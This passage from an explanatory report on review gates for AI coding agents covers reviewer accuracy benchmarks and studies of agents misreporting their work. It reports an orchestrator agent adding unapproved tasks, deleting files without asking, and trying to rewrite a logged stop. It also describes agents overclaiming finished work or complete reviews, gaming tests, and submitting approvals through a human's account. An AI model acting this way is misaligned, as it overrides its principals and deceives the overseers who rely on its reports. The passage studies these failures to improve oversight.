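Only one stop concerned something an agent had done on its own initiative. In three of the other seven cases, the orchestrator recorded a reason and continued. In two, the round stopped because a task had failed its own test. In one, the orchestrator broke its rules by deleting the stray files without asking, and the round then paused for the authors.

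In the remaining case, the orchestrator asked a book's authors whether to keep a chapter's figures or replace them, and took an unclear reply as consent. It added four tasks to a list that the authors had already approved. A reviewer agent pointed out that nobody had approved the additions, but rated this "serious", one level below blocking. The orchestrator edited the tasks and sent them out within two minutes.

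When the authors saw the new figures, they ordered the old ones restored, and the next check flagged that reversal as an undeclared change. The orchestrator logged a stop. Seconds later it ran a script to rewrite the entry as "yes, continued", but the script altered the wrong row, so the record of the stop remained. The orchestrator checked the next block four minutes later, in the same round, without hearing from the authors.

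Continuing may have done no harm, since the authors had asked for the reversal. The attempt to rewrite the log matters more, because if it had succeeded, the log would have shown them that the check passed. When the orchestrator both declares and records a stop, the stop holds only as long as the orchestrator doesn't override it or change the record.

The figure of 11 is probably too low. When Abdo and Brom read all 247 entries, they found further undeclared changes that the orchestrator had marked as acceptable. At least three times, it had also taken a new inventory that included changes made outside any task. Nobody can recompute the checks, because the orchestrator didn't save an inventory for each block.

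#### What the reviewer agents reported

The 111 surviving reviewer reports cover 20 documents and contain 508 findings, of which 75 were blocking. The first review produced a blocking finding for 15 of the 20 documents, including every specification and every task list. The most common complaint, cited 15 times, was that a specification made a technical claim without proof. The orchestrator was supposed to fix blocking findings before it showed a document to the authors, and to forward the other findings to them.

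The orchestrator also interfered with the reviewers' fresh context. Of 81 recorded prompts to reviewers, 39 contained text it had added, such as summaries of earlier findings and assurances that it had fixed them.

The executor agents left only one undeclared change in the project folders, but nobody ran the same work without the file lists and checks for comparison, so these may not be the reason. Abdo and Brom designed the workflow and were its only users. Claude Code did the analysis under their direction, using logs that Claude Code had also written. Abdo and Brom suggest moving the checks, the stops and the reviewers' prompts into code, and giving people a proper channel for requests during a round, but they did not test either change.

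### What the agent gets back

A refusal alone tells the coding agent too little to repair anything. In Sion and April's design, it receives a minimal counterexample, which for the crash fault might read:

```
violated:  a crash never causes a second charge
steps:     pay 40 euros with key A; stop the service after the charge;
           restart; pay 40 euros with key A
observed:  two charges of 40 euros
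```

The agent can reproduce the failure from the counterexample, but it doesn't see the test code or a suggested fix. It might still write a special case for that one counterexample, so all of the reviewer's tests run again on the repaired version. The agent may reject a counterexample that contradicts the specification. The loop ends after three rounds, and the report lists any guarantee that still fails as violated.

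*ExecCritic* (2026) also hides its test from the coding agent and returns only the results of running it. The agent gets five revisions, after which the controlling program submits the latest version even if it still fails. That may suit an experiment in which every task needs an answer, but at a release gate the same rule would let failing code through once the agent had used up its revisions.

Feedback also has to describe the current code. In *Looping Is Not Reliability*, Gao, Yang and Yang (2026) gave a language model correct programs and allowed it to leave them unchanged. The model broke 34 of 135 programs when it received a test failure from an earlier, faulty version, but only 4 when it received results from the current version. In a separate run, an earlier version of a program had shifted letters by 12 places instead of 4, and the old failure report led the model to change the shift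 back to 12.

Sometimes the specification needs to change rather than the code. If a customer complains that the service charged for only one of two identical train tickets, the coding agent may have followed the specification exactly. The process in *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) therefore checks whether the output follows the specification before choosing between repairing the code and approving a change to the specification. A new case becomes authoritative only when it is explicitly approved, and approved cases go into an archive that supplies tests for later versions. Without the first check, the loop could use all its attempts asking the coding agent to fix something that is somebody else's decision.

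### How many attempts to allow

More attempts give an agent more chances to repair faulty code, and also more chances to break working code. Gao and colleagues express the balance in a formula. Let q be the probability that the current program is correct, α the probability that a revision repairs a faulty program, and β the probability that it breaks a correct one. The expected change from one more revision is

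(1 − q)α − qβ

which is negative whenever q is greater than α/(α + β). If revisions repair 30 percent of faulty programs and break 10 percent of correct ones, the turning point is 0.3/0.4, or 75 percent. A program with a 90 percent chance of being correct would drop to 84 percent after another revision.

The effect appeared when a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, was forced to keep revising its solutions to 30 short Python problems. After one revision, 82.0 percent of the programs were correct. After two, only 67.3 percent were, although 84.7 percent had been correct at some point. The size of the drop won't carry over to current coding agents, which are far stronger, or to a sensible pipeline, which would stop once the tests passed. Saving each version that passes, and going back to it if a later revision fails, should still be worthwhile because it takes little effort.

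In a further experiment, Gao and colleagues used a stricter gate that admitted a revision only if it passed an additional set of tests. This removed the observed damage to correct programs, but the model also repaired fewer faulty ones, and the policy missed the target the researchers had set in advance.

Published limits on repair attempts vary. Madatha allows three by default, based on earlier work in which debugging lost most of its effect within two or three tries, though teams can set any number from one to five. *Counterexamples as Feedback for Agent Self-Correction* (2026), which concerns short text-matching patterns, allows two cycles, each with at most four new counterexamples and one repair. But in *WebWorld* (2026), agents repairing web pages fixed the harder faults only in rounds four to six, so a limit of three would have left those faults unfixed. Rounds after the sixth helped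 less and less.

Moreira's gate counts failed test runs for which the agent has recorded no cause, and blocks further runs once there are too many. A passing run or a written diagnosis resets the count. This is more informative than counting attempts, because it lets an agent continue if it is making progress and stops one that is guessing. A guessing agent could presumably still satisfy the rule with a poor diagnosis.

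### Wrongful blocks and endless reviews

A gate can also block finished work. Raw reviewer tests blocked most of the correct programs in Sion and April's study, and in Moreira's experiment the gate failed to register passing tests in 4 of 12 projects. In all four, the agent got past the gate by manually feeding it the output of a real test run, and reported doing so. The gate would also have accepted invented output.

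Two design mistakes contributed. The gate read the wording of the test report instead of the exit code, the number a program returns to signal success or failure, and it treated "no result seen" as "failed". Moreira concludes that making a gate harder to fool without making it more accurate leaves honest agents stuck. Rerunning a faulty test won't help, because it rejects the same correct program every time. When the agent disputes a test, a person or an independent reviewer has to decide.

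A reviewer agent can give different verdicts on the same code. Suppose it misses a certain defect 30 percent of the time and each review is independent. If the author agent may resubmit the same code until a review comes back clean, the defect gets through within three reviews about 66 percent of the time (1 − 0.7³). A blocking finding should therefore stay open, even after a later clean review, until there is evidence against it, such as a passing test on the new commit.

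Repeated reviews also use many tokens. Transcripts survive for three of Abdo and Brom's projects, though some are incomplete. In those projects, 51 reviews were repeats that the workflow didn't require, and they used 75 percent of the reviewers' tokens. One loosely worded instruction to "carry on with the adjustments and checks" led the orchestrator to have three documents reviewed six or seven times each within two hours. Thirty of the repeats followed a report with no blocking findings. Six of those thirty did produce a blocking finding, but the documents had changed since the earlier report, so the defects may have been new, missed earlier or not real. Abdo and Brom would let the person in charge decide on each repeat after seeing its cost. Reviewing only what has changed since the last report might use fewer tokens.

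Escalation shifts work to people. If a gate wrongly escalates 1 percent of 10,000 changes a day, somebody has to understand and decide 100 cases daily. The decision must also come through a channel that the agents can't use, because a study that Abdo and Brom cite found agents at a startup submitting approvals through their technical lead's account.

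## How many errors do reviewer agents catch, and how often are they wrong?

Whether a gate should stop work on a reviewer agent's finding depends on the reviewer's accuracy, measured by both recall and precision. Recall is the share of real defects that the reviewer finds, and precision is the share of its findings that are real. Recall alone is a poor measure of accuracy, because a reviewer that objected to every change would have a recall of 100 percent.

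Suppose a team makes 1,000 changes, of which 50 have a serious defect. Its reviewer flags 80 percent of the defective changes and 10 percent of the sound ones:

| | Defective | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |

Only 40 of the 135 alarms are correct, a precision of 30 percent. If the reviewer caught all 50 defects, 50 of 145 alarms would be correct, raising precision to just 34 percent. Halving the false alarms instead would raise it to 46 percent.

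Precision also depends on how common defects are. If 500 of the 1,000 changes were defective, the same reviewer would be right in 400 of 450 alarms, or 89 percent. Many benchmarks pair every faulty program with a correct one, so their precision figures are far higher than a team with mostly sound code would see. The false rejection rate, the share of sound work that a reviewer rejects, doesn't depend on the proportion of defective changes.

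### What a finding is worth

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the reviewer that OpenAI trained for its coding agent, Codex. They wanted it to report the findings with the highest expected value:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Let p be the probability that a finding is correct, S the time it saves if correct, V the time needed to check it and F the additional time lost if it is a false alarm. The finding is worth reporting when pS − V − (1 − p)F is positive, which means p must exceed (V + F)/(S + F). If V and F are 15 minutes each, a possible double charge that would take ten hours to sort out is worth reporting if it has a 5 percent chance of being real. A confusing variable name that would waste 20 minutes is worth reporting only if the finding has more than an 86 percent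 chance of being correct. A single confidence threshold for all findings is therefore a poor design.

OpenAI accepted somewhat lower recall to reduce false alarms, reasoning that developers bypass a noisy tool. It also gave the reviewer access to the whole repository and the ability to run code. Most earlier systems saw only the changed lines and perhaps a little surrounding code, which for the payment service might not show whether another function already holds the lock. With the added access and the ability to run code, GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for review improved the results further.

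In use, the reviewer commented on 36 percent of the pull requests that Codex had written entirely. Authors changed their code after 46 percent of those comments, compared with 53 percent of the comments on human-written pull requests. These rates only roughly measure precision, because an author may ignore a real bug or make a needless change to satisfy the reviewer. Codex and the reviewer use the same underlying model, and Trębacz and colleagues take the small difference between the two rates as a sign that the reviewer still works on that model's own code.

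In another, less reassuring test, they gave the reviewer less computation, and its recall fell faster on code written by Codex than on code written by people. The test set consisted of issues that an earlier reviewer model had raised and people had confirmed. It left out defects that nobody had noticed, and finding one of those didn't count toward recall, so the true recall is probably lower on both kinds of code.

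#### A reviewer for training

A reviewer can also score a model's attempts during training, where the values in the formula are different. Nobody reads the individual alarms, so checking them takes almost no human effort, but when the reviewer misses a fault, the model is rewarded for it and learns to repeat it. OpenAI therefore lets its training checks be over-sensitive. These checks can also use extra information about the task, whereas a reviewer serving people often has to infer what the developer wanted.

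Trębacz and colleagues warn against using one reviewer for both jobs. A model trained hard to satisfy an over-sensitive checker may learn to write overcautious or stylised code, which would frustrate users even if it had few bugs.

### Correct code that reviewers reject

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) measured both kinds of error on hardware designs written in Verilog. Each of its 114 pairs contains a correct module and a faulty one with the same specification. Most of the faults are real mistakes by code-generating models, and simulation confirmed every label. A reviewer saw one module at a time and had to judge it without running it.

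Eleven of the 12 models missed at most 3.5 percent of the faulty modules, and the other, Llama 3.3 70B, missed 26 percent. The models differed far more in how many correct modules they rejected, from 2 to 59 percent. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.4 both missed 3.5 percent of the faulty modules, but Haiku rejected 1.8 percent of the correct ones and GPT-5.4 rejected 28.9 percent. If those rates applied to the 1,000 changes above, Haiku would flag about 65 changes, of which 74 percent would be faulty, and GPT-5.4 would flag about 323, of which 15 percent would be faulty.

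Models repeatedly wrongly rejected modules because they misapplied Verilog's rules, objected to legal syntax, or invented timing and reset requirements that weren't in the specification. Llama correctly labelled 74 percent of the faulty modules as buggy but identified the actual fault in only 41 percent.

The models in the benchmark also missed real bugs more often than planted defects. On the same 42 designs, they missed 28 of 504 chances to catch a real bug but only 9 of 504 chances to catch a fault made by changing a single operator. A team that compares reviewers by planting simple defects will probably overestimate their recall, and should use bugs from its own history where it can.

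### When the answer key is wrong

False alarms are hard to measure because it is hard to be sure which programs are correct. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models more than 700 short Python tasks, each with a supposedly correct program and a faulty one, and asked whether each program met its requirement. In one set of tasks, GPT-4o rejected 26 percent of the supposedly correct programs when it had to give only a verdict, and 73 percent when it also had to explain any rejection and supply a fix.

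Jin and Chen classified the reasons in 4,190 explanations of wrongful rejections. Nearly half were based on an alleged logic error, often without an example that could prove it, and 14 percent were based on a requirement that didn't exist.

*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) audited the programs and then repeated the study in November with six newer models. The released tests for MBPP, the largest of the three task sets, defined their checks but never ran them, so every program that loaded passed, including 252 of the faulty ones. The 533 pairs in that set came from 91 tasks, so one mislabelled program could count several times. One task asked for the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input, and gave 4 as the answer for 5, although 4! is 24, which is not divisible by 5.

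Further tests against the written requirements exposed defects in 79 "correct" programs that had passed the audit. One round of these tests confirmed 39 new defects among programs that reviewers had rejected, and in 29 of those cases a reviewer had named the defect. The original scoring would have counted those findings as false alarms.

The table shows how the average false rejection rate changed:

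| Models and labels | Verdict only | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's five models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Farrag's six models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Farrag's six models, audited labels | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Farrag's six models, labels corrected after further tests | 3.7% | 5.9% |

Better models probably explain most of the first drop, though settings also changed. The later drops come mainly from better labels, although the audited set also includes Java programs. The rates in the last row may be slightly too low because Farrag looked for hidden defects mostly in programs that a reviewer had rejected. If programs that fail only at extreme numerical values count as correct, the rates in that row become 5.0 and 8.7 percent.

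Even the lowest rates produce many false alarms when defects are rare. In the example with 50 defective changes in 1,000, a reviewer with the rates in the bottom right of the table would raise about 106 alarms, slightly more than half of them false. The programs were also short, self-contained functions, far simpler than most pull requests.

### How the request changes the verdict

With every set of labels, asking for an explanation and a fix led the models to reject more correct programs. Farrag suggests one reason may be that models tend to accept the premise of a request, and a request for a fix implies that something is broken.

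The fixes are useful when the program is faulty. When reviewers correctly rejected an audited program, 93 percent of their fixes passed the task's tests, or 85 percent on the two strongest test suites. When they rejected a program labelled correct, 17.5 percent of their fixes failed the tests or didn't run. A pipeline should test a reviewer's fix before applying it.

Accuracy also depends on whether the model gives its verdict before or after its explanation. Jin and Chen's prompts asked for the verdict first, so any reasoning a model did in the explanation came too late to affect it. Mahmud tested the order on three of the weaker models. Putting the reason before the verdict raised accuracy by 8 percentage points on average. Telling the models to trace the logic step by step did not improve accuracy if the verdict still came first. Making both changes raised accuracy by 11 to 16 points,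 mostly by reducing false rejections. The changes had little effect on models that already reasoned at length before answering.

A reviewer that gives its verdict before its reasoning can contradict itself. Gemma 4 called one module correct, then explained that the module computed XOR where the specification required XNOR. Software reviews can also contradict themselves. In *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026), three Claude 5.5 models reviewed plausible but wrong patches to the Django web framework. They accepted fewer at a higher effort setting, but many of the reviews that accepted a patch had described its defect. An orchestrator that reads only the verdict would miss those warnings, so it should also read the findings.

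Mahmud asked three models for five answers each and used each model's majority verdict, but accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly. The five answers were identical for 93 to 94 percent of the modules, so a model that misapplies a rule usually repeats the error when asked again.

Better guidance can reduce both missed defects and false alarms. *MARQ* (2026), one of the few studies to measure review of something other than code, tested a reviewer of written requirements that combines a language model with knowledge from systems engineering. Claude Opus 5 on its own found 63 percent of the defects and raised false alarms on 26 percent of the sound items. As part of the combined reviewer, it found 83 percent and raised false alarms on 11 percent.

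### Reviewers on real pull requests

Nobody has a complete list of the defects in a real pull request, so *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) relies on the developer's response instead. A comment counts as useful if the developer changes the code to address it. Recall is the share of issues that the tool had raised, out of all those addressed after the review. A language model matches comments to changes, and experts who judged 125 of the same cases agreed with it on 86 percent.

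The strongest late-2026 benchmark that reports both recall and precision on real pull requests covers about 500,000 pull requests and 18 review tools, but its scores use only the pull requests where a person visibly responded. Between 21 March and 20 April 2026, Cubic Dev AI had the highest precision, 75.5 percent, with a recall of 46.6 percent. CodeRabbit had the highest recall, 49.9 percent, and its F1 score implies a precision of about 55 percent. So no tool raised more than half of the issues that developers went on to address.

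Precision depends on how developers respond, so it can fall when they postpone fixing a real bug and rise when they follow bad advice. Recall is probably overstated here too, because it leaves out issues that nobody noticed. When experts judged 150 comments without seeing the developer's response, they considered 61 percent to be real issues. Two of the researchers work for companies whose tools the benchmark ranks, which is a conflict of interest.

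An expert-written list of issues isn't clearly better. Zhang and colleagues also scored the tools on 50 pull requests in which experts had identified 136 issues. In 41 cases, at least three tools raised the same concern that wasn't on the list. Any of those concerns that were real would have counted as false alarms.

#### Recall on confirmed bugs

A more demanding test of recall starts from bugs that people have confirmed and fixed. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected 1,000 such bugs from 98 open-source projects and traced each to the pull request that introduced it. People had caught half of them before the merge and half after. The reviewer agents could explore the repository and run code, and nobody told them that the change contained a bug.

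Claude Opus 5 identified the bug in its first five comments in 71.9 percent of cases, for about $3 per review. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, did so in 47.7 percent. Opus 5 found 79.6 percent of the bugs that people had caught before the merge but only 64.2 percent of those they had missed. The second figure better indicates what a reviewer agent adds to an existing human review. The benchmark doesn't measure precision.

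Detection fell by up to 25.5 percent on 800 further tasks from two large private codebases. In those codebases, only 23 percent of bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46 percent in the open-source projects. Large changes were also harder to review. Zhang and colleagues found this too. In their study, F1 scores were nearly 28 points lower for changes of at least 1,000 lines than for those of 50 lines or fewer, almost entirely because recall dropped sharply. Splitting large changes is therefore likely to help reviewer agents as much as it helps people.

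When the agents missed a bug, they had usually opened the right file. They opened it in 96 percent of runs and commented on it in 80 percent, but identified the bug in only 56 percent. In one case, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request's description both stated what it was supposed to do. Agents ran code in only about 8 percent of their steps, so they rarely tested such statements.

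More computation improves recall, but the cheapest method did best for GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Method | Bugs named in first five comments | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|
| One review with the standard prompt | 57% | $1.8 |
| One review, with a prompt asking for a more complete list | 63% | $1.6 |
| A second agent improves the first review | 60% | $3.6 |
| Three reviews merged | 61% | $6.3 |
| Three reviews by different models merged | 60% | $6.2 |
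| Five reviews merged | 62% | $9.8 |

The standard prompt limited the model to reporting important findings, so the model probably left out some real bugs. The fuller prompt raised the average number of findings per review from 3.1 to 4.6, though some of the extra findings may be false alarms. The fuller prompt made almost no difference for Opus 5, which already wrote longer reviews.

#### Useful comments and correct diagnoses

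A review tool can make mostly useful comments and still miss most defects. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested review tools on 174 pull requests that each contained one known defect. Judge models rated 78 percent of Gemini Code Assist's comments as useful, but the tool found only 8 percent of the defects. The best systems, which ran on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third. Those models are older than Opus 5, but the tasks are also different, so the gap between a third and 72 percent isn't all due to better models.

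A reviewer can also flag the right place for the wrong reason. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on its benchmark, *SecPRBench*, which contains 265 real changes that introduced a security flaw into software such as Firefox and OpenSSL. A finding counts only if it explains how the flaw works. The models found between 32.5 and 78.1 percent of the flaws. Grok 4.6 and GPT-6 Sol found the most, and 23 flaws were missed by all eight models. In 68 percent of the misses, the agent had commented on a file containing the flaw but described a different problem. For example, one change to the network tool curl left a pointer to memory that the program had already released, but four agents reported that the program failed to release the memory.

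Such a finding might still stop the merge, but a coding agent that acts on it would fix something else, and the next review could approve the change with the flaw still in it. A benchmark that checks only the location of a finding, or only the verdict, would count these misses as successes.

### Checking findings with further agents

A pipeline can reduce false alarms by having a second agent check each finding before it reaches the author agent or a person. The first reviewer can then report everything it suspects. If it reports the double charge from simultaneous requests, the verifying agent receives that finding and the code, then writes and runs a test. If the test reproduces the double charge, the pipeline forwards the finding with the test as evidence. Otherwise, the pipeline drops the finding or marks it as unconfirmed.

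Suppose the verifier confirms 90 percent of the real findings and 20 percent of the false ones. The 135 alarms in the first example would fall to 55, of which 36 are right. Precision would rise from 30 to 65 percent, while recall would fall from 80 to 72 percent. The verifier would discard 76 false alarms but also four real defects, so a serious finding that it can't settle should stay open as unconfirmed.

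*PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) had agents search 20 whole repositories for bugs, with no pull request to narrow the search, and compared the findings with the 2,457 bugs that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. By that standard, precision never exceeded 8.1 percent. A panel of agents then checked a sample of the findings and had to demonstrate each bug on a realistic input. Two models judged each finding, and two others decided when the first two disagreed.

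The panel confirmed 84 percent of the findings that matched no bug on the maintainers' list. A person who graded 180 findings without seeing the panel's verdicts agreed with the panel on 93 percent of those that both could decide. Most of the apparent false alarms were therefore real bugs that nobody had fixed. The confirmed share ranged from 64 to 95 percent across models, so some reviewers need a verifier much more than others.

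Another method uses the reviewer's proposed fix to check whether the rejection was justified. Jin and Chen's filter runs both the original program and the fix. It overturns the rejection if both pass the tests and behave identically on extra generated inputs, or if the original passes and the fix fails. In the original study, this cut the average false rejection rate on the MBPP tasks from 69 to 29 percent. In Farrag's replication, which ran the tests properly, the rate over all the Python programs fell from 12.5 to 8.6 percent, but the share of faulty programs accepted rose from 0.8 to 1.2 percent because a faulty program can pass a weak set of tests.

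A verifier has to run the code that the author agent submitted. Farrag also tried OpenAI's coding agent as a reviewer that could run programs. In 168 of the 171 reviews where it ran any commands, it replaced the program with its own fix and then tested only the fix. It rejected 18 percent of the correct programs. A successful run of the fix is no evidence that the submitted program was broken, so the pipeline should require a failing test on the original commit.

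Verifying that a bug is real also doesn't show whether it is worth fixing. Paina and colleagues estimate that, at the maintainers' current pace, more than two-thirds of the valid bugs the agents reported would remain unfixed for at least ten years. The agents more often reported mistakes in arithmetic and comparisons, while maintainers more often fixed missing support for certain kinds of input. If every confirmed bug could block a merge, a pipeline would spend much of its time on bugs that its maintainers would not choose to fix.

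## Can reviewers catch false reports and deception?

A reviewer agent can find most of the bugs in a pull request and still accept a false account of how the author agent tested it. The reviewer can also misreport its own review, for example by approving files it never opened. In 2026 researchers measured both problems, mostly by comparing what agents reported with records of what they did.

### Error, misreport, gaming and deception

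Suppose the payment service still charges twice after a crash, although the coding agent has reported that the change is ready. The agent could have gone wrong in several ways:

| | What the agent did | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Overlooked the crash, and accurately listed the tests it ran | A test that covers the crash |
| Unsupported report | Reported that the crash test passes without running it | The log, which contains no such run |
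| Gaming of a check | Wrote a special case that recognises the test and returns the expected answer | A held-out test |
| Deception | Altered the log so that a reviewer would believe the test had passed | A separate record that the agent could not reach, and evidence of its purpose |

False reports and deception can overlap, but an agent that misreads a log may believe its own false report. An agent that games a test may openly describe the special case it wrote, but it is being deceptive if it presents the special case as a real repair to get the change accepted. Whether a report is deceptive depends on the agent's purpose, which the code and the report may not reveal.

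A missing CI record is enough for the gate to reject the claim, whatever the purpose behind it. If stopping the work required proof of dishonesty, most false reports would get through.

What the team should do next depends partly on the agent's intent. After an honest error, the agent can simply repair the code. After an unsupported report, somebody should run the missing test and check the agent's other claims about the same change. If the agent gamed the test, other agents may have found the same shortcut, so the team has to fix the test and recheck earlier changes that passed it. If the agent tried to deceive a reviewer, the team has reason to withdraw the agent's permissions and verify all its earlier work against outside records.

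Under the rubric in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, misbehaviour counts as severe if it was blatant and persistent, if the transcript contains evidence of malicious intent, or if the agent's actions had significant consequences. An agent that destroys data by mistake can therefore receive the same rating as one that meant to cause harm.

Reviewer agents can also look for cheating directly. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has language models read the transcripts of its evaluations. Each reviewer receives a list of known ways to cheat on the benchmark under review, with examples of what does and doesn't count, and a general category for anything new. The reviewer can also mark cases where cheating led directly to a successful result, so that CAISI can distinguish them from failed attempts to cheat.

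### How often agents misreport their work

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of everyday use, counted developers' complaints in 20,574 sessions with coding agents. A language model extracted episodes in which the developer objected to something the agent did, and a second pass removed those that the conversation didn't support. Of the 16,118 remaining episodes, 22.58 percent, or about 3,600, involved an agent misreporting the status of its own work. Typically, the agent said that a feature worked or a deployment had succeeded, and the developer replied that this wasn't true.

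Between February 2025 and April 2026, misreporting grew as a share of all episodes, while the number of episodes per developer message fell. Some of that growth may come from a shift towards command-line agents, where misreporting made up 26.7 percent of episodes, compared with 20.4 percent in code editors. The rise was not statistically significant within either type of tool.

Developers can complain only about false reports they notice, so the study probably misses many. Among episodes of all kinds with a visible resolution, the agent fixed the problem without a complaint in only 3 percent.

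*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked agents' reports against the agents' own records to find false reports that nobody had noticed. The sample was 435 reports, each from a different session drawn at random from SWE-chat, a collection of coding sessions that developers had agreed to share. A claim counted as unfaithful if the record contradicted it or if it went beyond what the record established. The lack of a test did not by itself make a claim unfaithful. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24 percent) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more.

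This is much higher than most teams would want to accept without checking, but it describes a particular group of users and models. The developers worked in public repositories and had opted into logging. Tang and colleagues also used SWE-chat as one of their two collections, so the studies are not fully independent. In the SWE-chat part of their data, Claude models wrote about 95 percent of the agent responses, and the sessions date from January to April 2026.

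Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSWE*, found a lower rate when they asked coding agents to build or improve other AI agents. The records contradicted 6 of 42 final reports on building new agents and 3 of 19 on trying to improve existing ones. Some reports admitted partial failure, but all nine that the records contradicted claimed that the work was complete. This suggests that a review gate should check reports of complete success most closely.

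Some of the AI agents built in *AgentSWE* also misreported their own work. In a separate set of tasks, coding agents added features to existing AI agents. In 13 of the 33 cases where they delivered a modified agent, that agent later reported outcomes that its own logs or stored data contradicted. One declared its run complete although four of its five required types of output were empty. The gates in a pipeline that builds an AI agent therefore have to check both the builder's reports and the product's.

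### True evidence for a false claim

Most of the false reports that Yang and colleagues describe contain some real work. To classify them, they collected cases in which a user had challenged a report and the agent had admitted the problem or corrected it. They sorted 339 claims into four categories:

| Category | Share of claims | Example | What the record established |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | "All clean" after a code check | The check ran on 236 files and applied no fixes; the retained output did not show that the files were free of errors |
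| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | Production is "deployed and healthy" with the new fix | The healthy result belonged to an older commit, and the new build had not started |
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | "Done" after 225 tests passed and the agent pushed its changes | The changes went to a different branch from the one in the pull request |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | A named audio function produces a stream without sound | A subagent had suggested this as a possible cause, but nobody had isolated it |

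The shares add up to more than 100 percent because some claims fit more than one category. They may also differ from the mix of false claims in all reports, since users notice some kinds more easily than others.

In these examples, the 225 tests did pass and the production service was healthy, but in each case the agent drew a broader conclusion than its evidence allowed. A reviewer therefore can't verify a report just by asking whether the agent did any testing. Reviewers could have caught the faulty deployment claim by tying the evidence to an exact commit, and the faulty "Done" report by comparing the pull request's latest commit with the agent's.

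False reports also take time to sort out. After a user challenged a claim, the conversation took an average of 4.3 more user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time (medians of three messages and 5.6 minutes). Some of that time went into finishing work the agent had wrongly reported as done, which would have taken time anyway.

### A detector that reads the work record

Yang and colleagues then built a detector based on the four categories. It splits a report into checkable claims. For each claim, it finds the relevant part of the record and returns a judgement with the supporting excerpt. If the payment agent reported that the crash test passes, the detector would look for the command that ran the test, its result and any later edits to the code.

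They compared it with a plain request to find any unfaithful claims in the report. Both methods used GPT-6 Astra and could read the same record. The rates below are for 2,356 claims in 409 reports, and the counts follow from those rates:

| | Detector | Plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims found | 421 of 484 (86.98%) | 289 of 484 (59.71%) |
| False alarms | 42 | 78 |
| Precision | 90.93% | 78.75% |

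Even with the full record, a strong model missed about two in five unfaithful claims when it wasn't given more specific instructions. In one report, an agent claimed that a list had "infinite scroll" when the user had to press a button to load more. The detector flagged this claim, but the model given the plain request missed it. The experiment can't show which part of the detector made it better, since its instructions, procedure and output format all differed from those of the plain request.

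The result may also somewhat overstate the detector's accuracy. The people who labelled the claims had designed the detector, and they acknowledge that their labels may share its errors. When the detector disagreed with the labels, it sometimes required more proof than a reasonable person would. For example, it rejected a claim that an installation command had created a certain file, because the agent hadn't checked for the file afterwards. The researchers accepted the claim, since that command normally creates the file.

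A low error rate per claim can still block many honest reports. The detector wrongly flagged 2.2 percent of the supported claims. If those errors were independent, an honest report with six claims would have about a 13 percent chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.978⁶). A gate should therefore request the missing evidence when a claim is flagged, and block the change only if that evidence doesn't arrive.

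### When the false report is a review

Reviewer agents also write reports, and *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested how accurately agents describe their own reviews. Its benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five tasks in which an agent must review a set of files and write a one-page brief. Three tasks involve code, such as a security audit of a billing service. The other two involve a collection of mathematical proofs and a software team's backlog. Each set contains 100 to 519 documents, with one to four planted defects.

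The researchers did not break any tools or put pressure on the agents. All the files in a task fit in each proprietary model's context, and the prompt asked the agent to explain how it had scoped its review. A program worked out from the transcript which files the agent or its subagents had read. It used a generous standard, counting a file as read if a tool's output included even one line found only in that file.

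Even so, agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs, or 67.9 percent. In 80.4 percent of those incomplete reviews, the brief was misleading because it claimed a complete review or did not mention the unread material. That rate ranged from 59 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What the reviewer did | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Read something from every file | 366 | 32.4% |
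| Skipped files and disclosed it | 152 | 76.8% |
| Skipped files and did not mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |

Reviewers that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects 1.8 times as often as those that read every file. Reviewers that disclosed gaps missed them even more often, partly because disclosure was common in the proof task, where the defects were hard to find. But their readers knew the review was incomplete and could ask for the rest.

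Smyth and colleagues chose tasks that require thorough reading, both because real codebases require it and because simpler sets of files did not reliably lead agents to overclaim. The 67.9 percent figure therefore shouldn't be applied to a review of a three-file pull request. A language model also judged whether each brief was misleading, though its verdicts were stable when the researchers repeated the judging. If agents recognised the test and behaved better as a result, the rates would be higher in ordinary use.

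#### Why a reviewer would overclaim

An agent can overclaim without intending to deceive. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward reports that look complete when the grader can't tell whether the agent did the work. The training tasks may also have been easy enough for models to do everything they reported, so they never had to learn the difference between finishing a task and claiming to have finished it. The experiment did not test either explanation.

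OpenAI attributed false claims by its o3 model to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful, and reported some success after rewarding admissions of failure. But the later GPT-5.6 models in OverclaimBench were still misleading in 93.6 percent of their incomplete reviews, so training against one kind of false report may not prevent others.

### What subagents changed

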